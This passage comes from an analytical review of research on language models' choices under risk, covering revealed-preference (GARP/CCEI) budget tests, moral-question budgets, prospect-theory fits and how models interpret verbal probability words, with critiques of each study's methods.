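The models' excess caution is more surprising because Song and colleagues told them to pay particular attention to the difference in expected value between the options, which should push choices towards risk neutrality. The instruction may also help to explain why o1-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, was bolder than GPT-4o in every city, though not significantly so in Dhaka. If o1-mini followed the instruction and did the arithmetic more reliably, its choices would be closer to risk neutrality. Its greater boldness brought it closer to the people in most cities, but made it bolder than them in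 Hong Kong. An experiment without the instruction would show how much the resemblance between the models' choices and people's depends on it.

The majority vote complicates the comparison a little further because it makes a mild preference look stronger. If a model chooses the safe option in 70% of runs, the majority of three runs is safe 78% of the time. The vote also hides how often a model gives different answers to the same question.

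GPT-4o did better than o1-mini at ranking the cities by caution. A planner may care more about which group is the most cautious than about how close a simulation is on average. From the boldest to the most cautious, the real order was Nanjing, Dhaka, Sydney and Hong Kong. GPT-4o's exponents gave the same order, while o1-mini's gave Nanjing, Hong Kong, Sydney and Dhaka. Four cities is a small sample, and since the lotteries differed as well as the people, GPT-4o may have been responding to the questions rather than the places. Sydney and Hong Kong are the cleanest comparison, because their questions differ only in scale, and a chooser with a fixed exponent would answer both sets alike. The people in Hong Kong were more cautious than those in Sydney. GPT-4o was also more cautious when it played people from Hong Kong than when it played people from Sydney, while o1-mini was less cautious.

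Within each city, the simulated people were too uniform. The estimates for the models formed a similar bell shape in every city, while the real distributions differed between cities and sometimes nearly had two peaks. Song and colleagues conclude that the models apply a generic attitude to risk that barely reflects local differences. This conclusion fits the shape of the distributions better than it fits GPT-4o's ranking of the cities. The researchers warn that policymakers who rely on simulated respondents could overestimate the public's caution.

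Song and colleagues also translated the prompts for Hong Kong and Nanjing into Chinese, which was closer to the respondents' everyday language. The simulations became less accurate in all four comparisons. The biggest change was in GPT-4o's exponent for Nanjing, which fell from 0.64, a mild dislike of risk, to 0.05, a severe one. The real respondents' exponent was 0.87. The other three changes were between 0.02 and 0.12. Song and colleagues suspect that training mostly on English text caused this, but they had no way to test it.

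## Splitting a budget between two assets

A budget test gives a model many opportunities to make inconsistent choices, unlike the three price lists, which give it none. The model gets a fixed amount to spend on two assets, and the experimenter repeats the question at different prices. After enough rounds, researchers can check whether a single preference ranking fits all the choices, without assuming a payoff exponent, a λ or any other formula for the preferences.

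In the version about risk, the two things are assets, and a coin toss decides which one pays 1 dollar per unit. Someone who holds 2 units of asset A and 5 of asset B gets 2 dollars or 5 dollars with equal probability. Spending the whole budget on the cheaper asset gives the highest expected value. Holding equal amounts of both removes the risk, so a cautious person gives up some expected value to make the amounts more equal.

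### Two purchases that contradict each other

Suppose A costs 1 per unit and B costs 2. A chooser with a budget of 12 buys 2 units of A and 5 of B. Later A costs 2 and B costs 1, and the same chooser buys 5 units of A and 2 of B.

| Prices of A and B | Cost of 2 A and 5 B | Cost of 5 A and 2 B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12 (bought) | 9 |
| 2 and 1 | 9 | 12 (bought) |

At the earlier prices, the chooser bought 2 units of A and 5 of B, although 5 of A and 2 of B would have cost 9 and left 3 to buy more. At the later prices, the chooser bought 5 of A and 2 of B, although 2 of A and 5 of B would have cost 9 and left 3. No ranking in which more is better fits both purchases.

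To state the rule in general, write pₜ for the prices in round t, xₜ for the bundle bought, and pₜ·xₛ for what the bundle from round s would have cost in round t. If pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, the chooser could have afforded xₛ and took xₜ, which reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ. Such preferences can also form a chain, from xₜ to xᵣ and from xᵣ to xₛ. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that whenever the choices reveal a preference for xₜ over xₛ, directly or through a chain,

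pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

In words, xₜ must not have been the cheaper of the two when the chooser bought xₛ.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy this axiom if and only if they maximise some continuous, increasing and concave utility function. Andrews (2026) stresses the "if and only if" in *Revealed Rationality*. Choices that satisfy the axiom cannot fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same data, because some utility function explains them. Usually many such functions do, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

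Most people contradict themselves at least once over many rounds, so researchers also measure how bad the contradictions are. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) counts a comparison only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e·pₜ·xₜ, where e is a number between 0 and 1. The index is the largest e at which the choices satisfy the axiom. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 9 out of 12 both times, so the contradiction disappears at e = 9/12 and the index is 0.75. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, interpret the gap between the index and 1 as an upper bound on the share of the budget that a person wastes through inconsistent choices, which is 25% here. If one of the rejected bundles had cost 11 instead of 9, the index would be 11/12, or about 0.92, because dropping one of the two comparisons is enough to remove the contradiction.

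The index depends only on the worst contradiction, so one mistake when the prices are very unequal can greatly lower the score of someone who chose sensibly in every other round. This makes individual scores unreliable. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, people's scores in two parts of the same experiment had a correlation of −0.03, and Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found low reliability in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. Ranking two language models on a small difference in the index would therefore be rash.

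### How often random choices pass

A coherence test is useful only if incoherent choosers fail it, and two rounds are too few for that. With the same two sets of prices, a chooser who splits the 12 at random would usually pass. When A costs 1 and B costs 2, the purchase would also be affordable at the other prices only if it includes at least 4 units of B, which happens a third of the time. When the prices are swapped, the purchase must instead include at least 4 units of A, which also happens a third of the time. The choices contradict each other only if both conditions are met, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so random choices pass 89% of the time.

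These two budget lines cross in the middle, at 4 units of each asset. If the later prices were 2 and 1.9, the lines would cross close to the end where all the money goes to B, and random choices would pass the test about 96% of the time. If both prices rose or fell together, the lines would never cross, and nobody could fail. Choi and colleagues point out that data from real markets have this problem, since budget lines there rarely cross. Experimenters can choose prices that make the lines cross often, and they can add more rounds. With 25 rounds, there are 300 pairs of purchases that might be inconsistent.

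Researchers usually check the test by simulating people who choose at random and counting how many violate the axiom. For the 25 rounds in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 99.9% of the simulated choosers did.

Because the difficulty varies so much, an index is hard to interpret without knowing which budgets were used. The Dutch adults in Choi and colleagues' large survey had an average index of 0.881. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports that in an experiment with three assets and 50 rounds, only 20 of 154 people satisfied the axiom, and the average index was 0.870.

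### GPT-3.5 and 347 people

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two things at new, randomly drawn exchange rates. The task had four versions. In the risk version, the model divided the points between two assets with even odds of paying. In the other three, it divided them between money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. With 25 rounds per run and 100 runs per version, the model made 10,000 decisions. The researchers gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

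Chen and colleagues then changed the presentation without changing the budgets. One condition stated the return as 1.25 points for 1 dollar instead of "1 point returns 0.8 dollars". Another had the model choose from a list of 11 options on the budget line instead of choosing any amount freely. The table gives the average index in each condition.

| Task | GPT runs with no violation | GPT, original wording | People, original wording | GPT, reworded prices | GPT, 11 options |
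|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT scored above the human average in all four tasks. The changes in presentation lowered GPT's scores more than people's. After the rewording, GPT nearly stopped responding to prices in the risk task. The correlation between an asset's relative price and the relative amount bought, which should be strongly negative, went from −0.98 to −0.05.

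The original experiment used a temperature of 0. Raising it to 0.5 or 1 barely changed the index, although the researchers excluded the 4.7% and 9.8% of cases, respectively, in which the model gave no usable answer. GPT also chose in much the same way whether its persona was a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school education or a college graduate, or an Asian or an African American decision maker.

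Chen and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests the model isn't biased. But scores and preferences did differ between demographic groups in their experiment with people, so a model that plays a young child and an elderly person identically is a poor simulation of either. Personas shifted the estimates a lot in Jia and colleagues' study, but its prompt, unlike Chen and colleagues' prompt, told the models to consider the person's risk preferences.

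### A perfect score without good judgement

Someone who spends the whole budget on asset A in every round, whatever the prices, never violates the axiom, because the choices are consistent with caring almost exclusively about A. But this is a poor way to invest when both assets are equally likely to pay out. If A costs 2 and B costs 1, a budget of 12 buys either a 50% chance of 6 dollars from A or the same chance of 12 dollars from B.

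Choi and colleagues use a stricter test that can catch this. It also checks for dominance, the principle that nobody should take a gamble when another one is unambiguously better. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), by Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, describes versions of the index that measure how far the budgets have to shrink before the choices fit a utility function that respects dominance, or one that follows expected utility. The person who only buys A has an ordinary index of 1, but their index under the dominance version is at most 0.5, because 6 units of B would have provided the same gamble for half the money.

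Chen and colleagues checked how GPT responded to prices because they worried that it might be repeating some fixed choice. That check misses some fixed choices, such as answering "50 points each" in every round regardless of the prices. A model that does this has an index of exactly 1. Its price correlation is −1, the best possible value, because 50 points buy less of an asset when its price rises.

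GPT wasn't doing that, but its estimated preferences suggest a rule that is nearly as simple. Chen and colleagues fitted a payoff exponent and a weight for each of the two goods. GPT's exponents for the four tasks were 0.49, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.49, and its weights were all close to one half. The human exponents varied much more, from 0.33 for sharing money with a stranger to 0.98 for money today or in a month. With equal weights and an exponent of a, a chooser spends points on A and B in the ratio

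(return on A / return on B)^(a / (1 − a))

At a = 0.5 this is the ratio of the returns. If A returns 0.8 dollars per point and B returns 0.2, the chooser puts 80 points on A and 20 on B. So the estimates for GPT are close to those for a model that splits the points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt, whether the numbers describe assets, dates, strangers or tomatoes.

This is a guess from the averages, but it would explain why the personas had no effect. It might also partly explain why the rewording made the results worse. The larger number belongs to the better deal in the original prompt, but to the worse deal when the prompt gives the points needed for 1 dollar, so a model that still leans towards the larger number will buy too much of the expensive asset.

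Chen and colleagues also suggest that GPT fell back on equal splits when the wording was unfamiliar. But a model that always split the points equally would have scored 1, so GPT must have split them unequally in some rounds. The researchers also sent the 25 questions in one uninterrupted series. If the model had access to its earlier answers, it could reuse the same rule in each round, and separate conversations would have been a harder test.

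Satisfying the axiom doesn't require reasoning either. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* found that roundworms choose their food as if they were maximising a utility function.

### Moral questions and expert roles

Later budget tests used somewhat newer models, but none described here includes a current one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) covers the most recent models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but it tests its axioms on single forced choices rather than budget splits.

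In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025), the budget consists of answers to moral questions. Seror asked 39 models in October 2024 how far they agreed with five statements, on a scale from 0 to 5. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits a lot. After one free round, each model went through 160 rounds in which it picked one of 100 ready-made sets of five answers. All the sets in a round satisfied an equation such as

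2a + b + c + d + e = 12

where the letters are the distances of the five answers from some extreme position, for example strong disagreement with everything. Moving away from that position on the question with the 2 costs twice as much as on the others. Seror varied both the extreme position and the expensive question, so a model with stable moral views had to trade them off in many different ways.

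The highest index was 0.417, for an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is much lower than the scores for budgets of points, but the scales aren't comparable. A model could choose only from a random sample of 100 sets, which might not include the one it would have preferred. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options. Seven of the 39 models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, had a higher index than at least 95% of their simulated choosers. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have reached this level by chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not among the seven.

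One advantage of this design is that repeating the same answer doesn't help. Several models picked "Option 1" round after round, which was no better than guessing because the options were in random order. Mistral Medium added a note to one answer that it was "just a random selection".

Seror takes the results as evidence that the seven models have approximately stable moral preferences with a shared core. The evidence for stability is moderate, because seven is clearly more than two, but most models failed. The shared core is more doubtful. Seror's estimates of the seven models' ideal answers all fell between 2.2 and 3.1, near the middle of the scale, and the five questions had roughly equal weight. Random answers should give much the same estimates, because the extreme positions are spread evenly over both ends of every question.

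Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave Chen and colleagues' budget task to o1-mini. A system prompt made the model a plain assistant, a biotechnology expert or an economist, and each role had 100 runs of 25 rounds. The average index was 0.916 for the plain assistant, 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialisation makes a model less rational.

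The numbers are hard to believe. In Chen and colleagues' task, returns range from 0.1 to 1 dollar per point, so even the worst possible choices give an index of at least 0.1. If Wen used the same range, an average of 0.127 means that the biotechnology expert put nearly all its points on the worse asset whenever the two returns differed most, whichever asset that was. Missing or misread answers seem more likely to explain this than the priorities of a biotechnologist.

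The comparison with the plain assistant is also weaker than the averages suggest. Wen counts 99 GARP violations for the plain assistant, 88 for the biotechnology expert and 100 for the economist. If these are failed runs out of 100, the plain assistant almost never passed either. Wen also quotes an index of 0.873 for the GPT model that Chen and colleagues tested, but that model's averages with the original wording were all above 0.99. An expert role may well make choices less coherent, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

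### Scoring and training without an answer key

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in experiments of this kind, language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. Andrews wants to use the axioms to improve the models, not just diagnose them.

A coherence test needs only the model's own choices, while most training signals depend on human feedback or known answers. In Andrews's proposal, a program generates budgets, the model chooses what to buy, and the program computes a penalty of 1 − CCEI, which is zero for coherent choices. One batch of questions might be about groceries and the next about a retirement portfolio, and the model would keep the same role throughout each batch. Developers could report the penalty as a score or add it to the training objective. Andrews would also describe the same problem in several ways and penalize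 a model for contradicting itself, as GPT-3.5 did when it changed its choices after a rewording.

The same approach works for beliefs. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60% and no rain 50%. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.10 and gets back exactly $1 whether or not it rains. The largest guaranteed loss per dollar of stakes can serve as the penalty. A more demanding test checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain all of a model's investments. Andrews found no study that had run this test on a language model, and his own paper contains no experiments.

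A model could reduce the budget penalty to zero by always buying asset A. Andrews acknowledges more generally that a perfectly coherent model has well-defined beliefs and goals but that "both could be terrible", so he wants to use the penalties only alongside other training signals. A dominance check would rule out the always-A strategy, though a model with harmful goals could still pass it.

Aguiar and Kashaev raise more practical objections. Researchers have to choose how much weight to give the penalty, it may interfere with training in unexpected ways, and the index is an unreliable measure. They prefer to put the coherence into the training data. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers whose purchases all satisfy the axiom and used them to train Chronos-2, Amazon's model for forecasting series of numbers. The trained model then predicted the choices of the 154 people in the three-asset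 experiment. Its error was 31% lower than without this training for the next round and 17% to 18% lower over 5 to 15 rounds, even though most of those people had violated the axiom. Chronos-2 only forecasts people's purchases, so the experiment doesn't test whether such data would make a language model's own choices more coherent.

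## Does prospect theory fit, and does it survive verbal odds?

Wang and colleagues tested Jia and colleagues' assumption that a prospect-theory formula describes how language models choose. Their study, posted in August 2025 and later revised, uses the same three lists of lotteries but asks about each row separately and many times, so the answers can contradict the formula. They then replaced the stated odds with words such as "likely", because the odds in real decisions are often given in words.

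They used seven models. Five have downloadable weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, and Qwen2.5 in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, are commercial.

### Thirty-five questions, 256 times each

The payoffs use the same numbers as the Vietnamese original, but in dollars. The top prize is $1,700, and the payoffs are about twice as large as in Jia and colleagues' version. In each of the 35 rows, the model picks the safer option K or the riskier option U. It answers each question 256 times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes 8,960 choices per condition. The rows come in random order, so the model can switch back and forth between the options.

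Prospect theory assigns each option a value, V(K) and V(U). A softmax rule turns the difference into a probability of choosing K:

P(K) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(K) − V(U))))

Wang and colleagues look for the exponent, λ and weighting parameter that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. They judge the result with two measures. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and the observed share of K choices. McFadden's pseudo-R² compares the fitted formula with a baseline that ignores the lotteries, such as a coin flip:

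R² = 1 − ln(likelihood of the fitted formula) / ln(likelihood of the baseline)

It is 0 if the formula does no better than the baseline, and negative if it does worse. An acceptable fit needs an R² of at least 0.10 and an error of at most 0.20. These are the results for the five open models with stated odds:

| Model | R² | Mean absolute error | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | 0.33 | no, fails both |
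| Mistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.16 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.05 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.07 | 0.26 | no, fails both |
| Qwen2.5-32B | over 0.22 | 0.16 | yes |

Wang and colleagues conclude that only sufficiently large models behave as prospect theory describes, and recommend using models with at least 14 billion parameters. The table doesn't support this very well, because the 14-billion-parameter model fails both thresholds while two models half its size pass. The 14-billion-parameter model also has the most human-looking loss aversion of the five (λ = 1.91), so a plausible λ doesn't show that the formula describes a model's choices.

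Qwen2.5-7B passes with the smallest error, but its parameter estimates are very odd. Its λ is 0.01, the lowest value the search allowed, so a loss counts a hundredth as much as an equal gain. Its weighting parameter is 3.65. At that value, a 10% chance counts as less than 0.1%, so raising the prize in list 1 from $68 to $1,700 hardly changes the predicted choice. The formula fits well because it can reproduce choices that barely depend on the prize. This is useful to know about Qwen2.5-7B, but it hardly shows that the model behaves as prospect theory describes.

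### A missing parameter

The choice rule has no parameter for how consistently a model picks the option it values more. In the first row of list 1, K has an expected value of $19.00 and U $11.30. If a model is risk neutral (an exponent of 1) and doesn't distort probabilities, the rule predicts that it picks K 99.95% of the time. A risk-neutral but inconsistent model might pick K only 78% of the time. An exponent of 1 can't produce that share, but an exponent of 0.5 shrinks the values to 4.11 and 2.84, and the rule then predicts 78%. The fit would therefore make this model look risk averse. All five fitted exponents lie between 0.43 and 0.60, and some of that apparent risk aversion may be inconsistency.

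The rule's predictions also depend on the currency unit. If the same payoffs are in cents, an exponent of 0.5 makes every value ten times larger, and the predicted share of K rises from 78% to nearly 100%. Fitting the same choices would then give a different exponent.

Many models of choice multiply the difference in values by a sensitivity parameter estimated from the data. This removes the dependence on the currency, but Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur show in *Psychological parameters have units* that the units of the sensitivity parameter depend on the risk aversion parameter. As a result, the two estimates are strongly correlated, and sensitivities can't be compared between people with different attitudes to risk. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne warn in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* that strong correlations between parameters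 make them harder to estimate and interpret. Ge and colleagues, whose fits include a parameter for decisiveness, treat their estimates as a compact summary of behaviour, not as a mechanism.

Indecision also limits the R². If a model picked K 70% of the time in every row, a formula that predicted exactly 70% would have zero error but an R² of only 0.12 against a coin flip. So a low R² can mean that the formula is wrong or that the model is erratic, and the error helps to tell which.

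The prompt adds to the uncertainty in two ways. First, it shows the model some of its previous choices, up to 15 according to the description of the prompt and 10 according to the table of settings. A run of K answers could encourage another K, in which case the 8,960 choices contain less information than 8,960 independent ones would. Second, the printed template lists U first, and shuffling the lotteries doesn't stop a model from favouring the first option or a particular letter.

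### Betting on a word

To replace odds with words, Wang and colleagues first had to match each word to a probability for each model. They inferred the match from the model's choices instead of asking it for a number. Option K offered a stated chance of winning $100, and option U offered the same prize with a word, such as "likely to win $100". The stated chance went from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. The word's probability is the stated chance at which the model picks each option half the time.

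The first attempt by Wang and colleagues, which used long phrases such as "It's extremely certain to", failed. Some models switched back and forth as the stated chance rose, and Qwen2.5-7B preferred a 15% chance of $100 to being "extremely certain" to win it. The researchers then used 14 short expressions from *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the values of eight of them, in per cent.

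| Word | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 88 | 97 | 83 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| highly likely | 56 | 68 | 67 | 55 | 95 | 71 | 61 |
| likely | 42 | 58 | 5 | 42 | 65 | 50 | 46 |
| probable | 44 | 87 | 3 | 27 | 55 | 48 | 33 |
| possible | 36 | 52 | 5 | 38 | 55 | 4 | 4 |
| uncertain | 35 | 48 | 36 | 29 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
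| unlikely | 33 | 38 | 20 | 19 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| highly unlikely | 33 | 28 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues report that the models rank the words in the same order and give them values broadly similar to people's. This is fair for the top and bottom of the scale, but there are large exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B puts "likely" at 5% and "highly unlikely" at 19%. Llama-3.1-8B gives nearly the same value to every word from "possible" down.

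The 4% for "possible" in both commercial models implies that they would rather have a stated 5% chance of $100 than a "possible" $100. Models give a much higher number when asked directly. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions. The average for "possible" was about 51, compared with about 37 in studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but mostly gave them somewhat higher values.

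The two studies used different models, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 4% versus 51%. A bet measures both how the model interprets a word and how strongly it avoids vague odds. If GPT-5-mini interprets "possible" as 40% or 50% but still chooses a stated 5% chance instead, the 4% figure reflects its avoidance of vagueness and is a poor estimate of what the word means to it. In the closest human experiment, *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, one group of bilinguals assigned numbers to 29 such words and a second group took paid gambles worded with them. The second group showed no sign of risk aversion, though they weren't choosing between verbal and numerical odds.

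Petridis and colleagues also ran a round-trip test, which helps to explain the odd values for the small models. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a word that describes it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stands for. GPT-5's answers were off by 4.6 points on average. Those of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were off by 26 to 28 points, slightly worse than the 25 points that always answering 50 would give.

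Context can also change the value of a word. Belem and colleagues asked models to judge from a speaker's wording how sure the speaker was of a statement. Seven of ten models gave broadly human-like numbers, but whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers much more than people's. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer test questions with words of confidence, then fit a number to each word from how often the answers using it were correct. These numbers also differed substantially from human readings. "What the model means by *likely*" could refer to the number it states, the bet it accepts or how often it is right when it uses the word, and there is no reason to expect all three to agree.

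### Replacing the numbers

In the last stage, Wang and colleagues replaced the probabilities 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% in the lotteries with words, in one option or both, and fitted the parameters again. They did this in four rounds, each with different replacements. If a word is equivalent for the model to the number it replaces, a change in the model's choices is a failure of invariance.

The argument depends on the words closely matching the stated odds. They were supposed to differ from those odds as little as possible while still fitting how people use the words. The next table shows the words chosen for each model, with their values from the betting stage in brackets.

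| Model | Instead of 10% | Instead of 30% | Instead of 70% | Instead of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | very unlikely (31) | likely (42) | almost certain (88) | almost certain (88) |
| Mistral-7B | highly unlikely (28) | very unlikely (29) | highly likely (68) | almost certain (97) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | somewhat likely (9) | uncertain (36) | almost certain (83) | highly likely (67) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | very unlikely (11) | somewhat unlikely (26) | highly likely (55) | almost certain (92) |
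| Qwen2.5-32B | somewhat likely (46) | somewhat unlikely (22) | probable (55) | almost certain (98) |

Nine of the 20 replacement phrases differ by more than ten percentage points from the odds they replace. For Llama-3.1-8B, 70% and 90% become the same phrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase for 70% means a higher probability than the phrase for 90%, and for Qwen2.5-32B the phrase for 10% means a higher probability than the phrase for 30%. If this table is printed correctly, the lotteries in words have different odds from the originals. In the first row of list 1, with stated odds, K has an expected value of $19.00 and U $11.30. With both options in words, and Qwen2.5-32B's own values for those words, K's expected value is about $14 and U's about $36, so a sensible chooser would switch from K to U.

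The refitted estimates are below. Each cell gives the payoff exponent, λ and the weighting parameter, in that order.

| Model | Stated odds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59, 0.01, 0.75 | 0.61, 0.01, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.01, 0.76 | 0.46, 0.01, 1.02 | 0.59, 0.01, 1.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53, 0.57, 0.58 | 0.57, 0.01, 0.56 | 0.57, 0.01, 0.54 | 0.38, 2.26, 1.41 | 0.44, 0.27, 1.33 |
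| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43, 0.01, 3.65 | 0.01, 4.00, 1.16 | 0.25, 4.00, 0.99 | 0.01, 4.00, 1.04 | 0.34, 4.00, 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50, 1.91, 0.90 | 0.44, 1.92, 0.93 | 0.41, 2.85, 0.98 | 0.56, 2.19, 1.46 | 0.59, 2.53, 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60, 1.21, 0.87 | 0.57, 1.34, 0.78 | 0.56, 0.95, 0.81 | 0.65, 2.01, 0.61 | 0.61, 1.82, 0.66 |

Wang and colleagues point out that most exponents stay fairly stable while λ and the weighting parameter move a lot. Bad matches between phrases and probabilities should affect the weighting parameter, because replacing 10% with a phrase worth 46% has the same effect in the formula as distorting the probability. The movement in λ is harder to explain, because λ is determined by list 3, which seems to have kept its numbers. Every lottery in that list has even odds, for which the replacement table has no word. In that case, the change in λ would not reflect a new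 attitude to losses. It could come only from the exponent that the fit shares across the three lists, or from changes in the earlier choices in the prompt.

Qwen2.5-7B's λ jumps from the lowest permitted value to the highest, 4.00, and stays there. In rounds 1 and 3 the exponent is also at its minimum of 0.01. With that exponent, $5 and $1,700 have almost the same value, so the formula predicts about 50% for K in every row, whatever λ is. The confidence interval for λ therefore runs from 0.01 to 4.00 in both rounds, and the estimate of 4.00 isn't evidence that the model is extremely loss averse. In round 3 the observed shares were on average 39 points away from the predictions, so the model was choosing quite decisively, in a pattern that prospect theory couldn't reproduce.

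Replacing stated odds with words sometimes improved the fit. In round 4, R² rose from 0.09 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.34 for Qwen2.5-14B, and both models passed the thresholds they had failed with stated odds. Qwen2.5-14B is probably the best evidence for Wang and colleagues' main claim, because only one of its four words is badly matched and its parameters still changed. For the other models, the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of different odds.

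### The same theory with hardly any loss aversion

Marks and Vollberg (October 2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They wanted to know whether models choose according to how they say outcomes would feel. Nine chat models rated gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), and also chose between gambles and sure amounts.

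Each model simulated 30 participants, who made 90 choices each. A third of the choices were between a guaranteed £0 and a gamble with an even chance of a gain or a loss. Another third were between an even chance of a gain and a smaller sure gain, and the rest were the same but with losses. In the main condition, each question was asked in a separate conversation, and the gamble came first in half of the questions.

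Marks and Vollberg compared five explanations of the choices: expected value, expected utility, two versions of prospect theory, and a formula based on the model's own feeling ratings. All but the last include a parameter for decisiveness. They ranked the explanations by the Bayesian information criterion, which favors better fit and penalizes each extra parameter. Prospect theory ranked first for eight of the nine models.

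| Model | Gamble taken when worth more / less / the same | R², expected value | R², prospect theory | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% / 11% / 32% | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% / 6% / 26% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 54% / 57% | −0.05 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5-nano | 100% / 0% / 14% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% / 3% / 28% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
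| Grok 4.3 | 97% / 9% / 38% | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% / 10% / 38% | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% / 21% / 23% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% / 23% / 11% | −0.24 | −0.13 | 1.59 |

The values of λ range from 0.88 to 1.59, all below the human average of about 2. The top value overstates the models' loss aversion, because it belongs to Llama 4 Maverick, the one model whose choices prospect theory doesn't fit. The next highest is 1.19. By these estimates, seven of the eight well-fitted models would need a possible win of between £5.10 and £5.70 to accept a bet with an even chance of losing £5, while Tversky and Kahneman's median student wanted about twice the possible loss.

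Prospect theory can fit best with so little loss aversion because it includes expected value as a special case, with an exponent and λ of 1. It can therefore explain everything expected value does and a bit more, including the preference most models show for the sure option in ties. The clearest example is a second task, about buying stocks. GPT-5-nano bought every stock with a positive expected return and none with a negative one, and it declined all 184 whose possible gain and loss were equal. Expected value has an R² of 0.85 on this task and prospect theory 0.99, with a λ of 1.11. But any λ slightly above 1 would predict the same refusals, so Marks and Vollberg treat this estimate as meaningless. A rule of declining stocks with an expected return of zero would explain the refusals equally well.

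The models' feeling ratings were very different from their choices, just as the numbers they gave for the word "possible" didn't match how they chose. When a model rated one outcome at a time, it reported strong feelings even for small amounts, and eight of the nine models generally rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, the ratings became nearly proportional to the money. The formula based on feelings didn't reliably predict choices better than formulas based on money.

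Both verdicts can be right because the studies used different standards. A ranking of five formulas shows only which is best, while Wang and colleagues' thresholds test whether one formula is good enough. This difference doesn't fully explain the verdicts, because eight of Marks and Vollberg's models would also clear an R² of 0.10. But Marks and Vollberg's gambles were easier to describe. They all had even odds, so they didn't test probability weighting, the part of the theory that Wang and colleagues' lists 1 and 2 test hardest.

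The studies also had different rules about reasoning. Wang and colleagues told their open models to answer without reasoning, and let GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash reason but not calculate expected values. They defend this as close to classic experiments that ask for quick, intuitive answers, but concede that it may artificially limit the models. It also changes what the fitted parameters describe, because a model that would normally calculate and compare expected values has to choose some other way. Marks and Vollberg did not forbid these calculations, and several of their models came close to choosing by expected value.

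Seeing its own earlier answers may also affect a model's choices. When Marks and Vollberg showed Kimi K2.5 its earlier ratings and choices, it took the better gamble 74% of the time instead of 94%, and the worse one 26% of the time instead of 10%. Prospect theory's R² fell from 0.65 to 0.26. GPT-5-nano's choices barely changed under the same treatment.

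## Stated odds against a record of past outcomes

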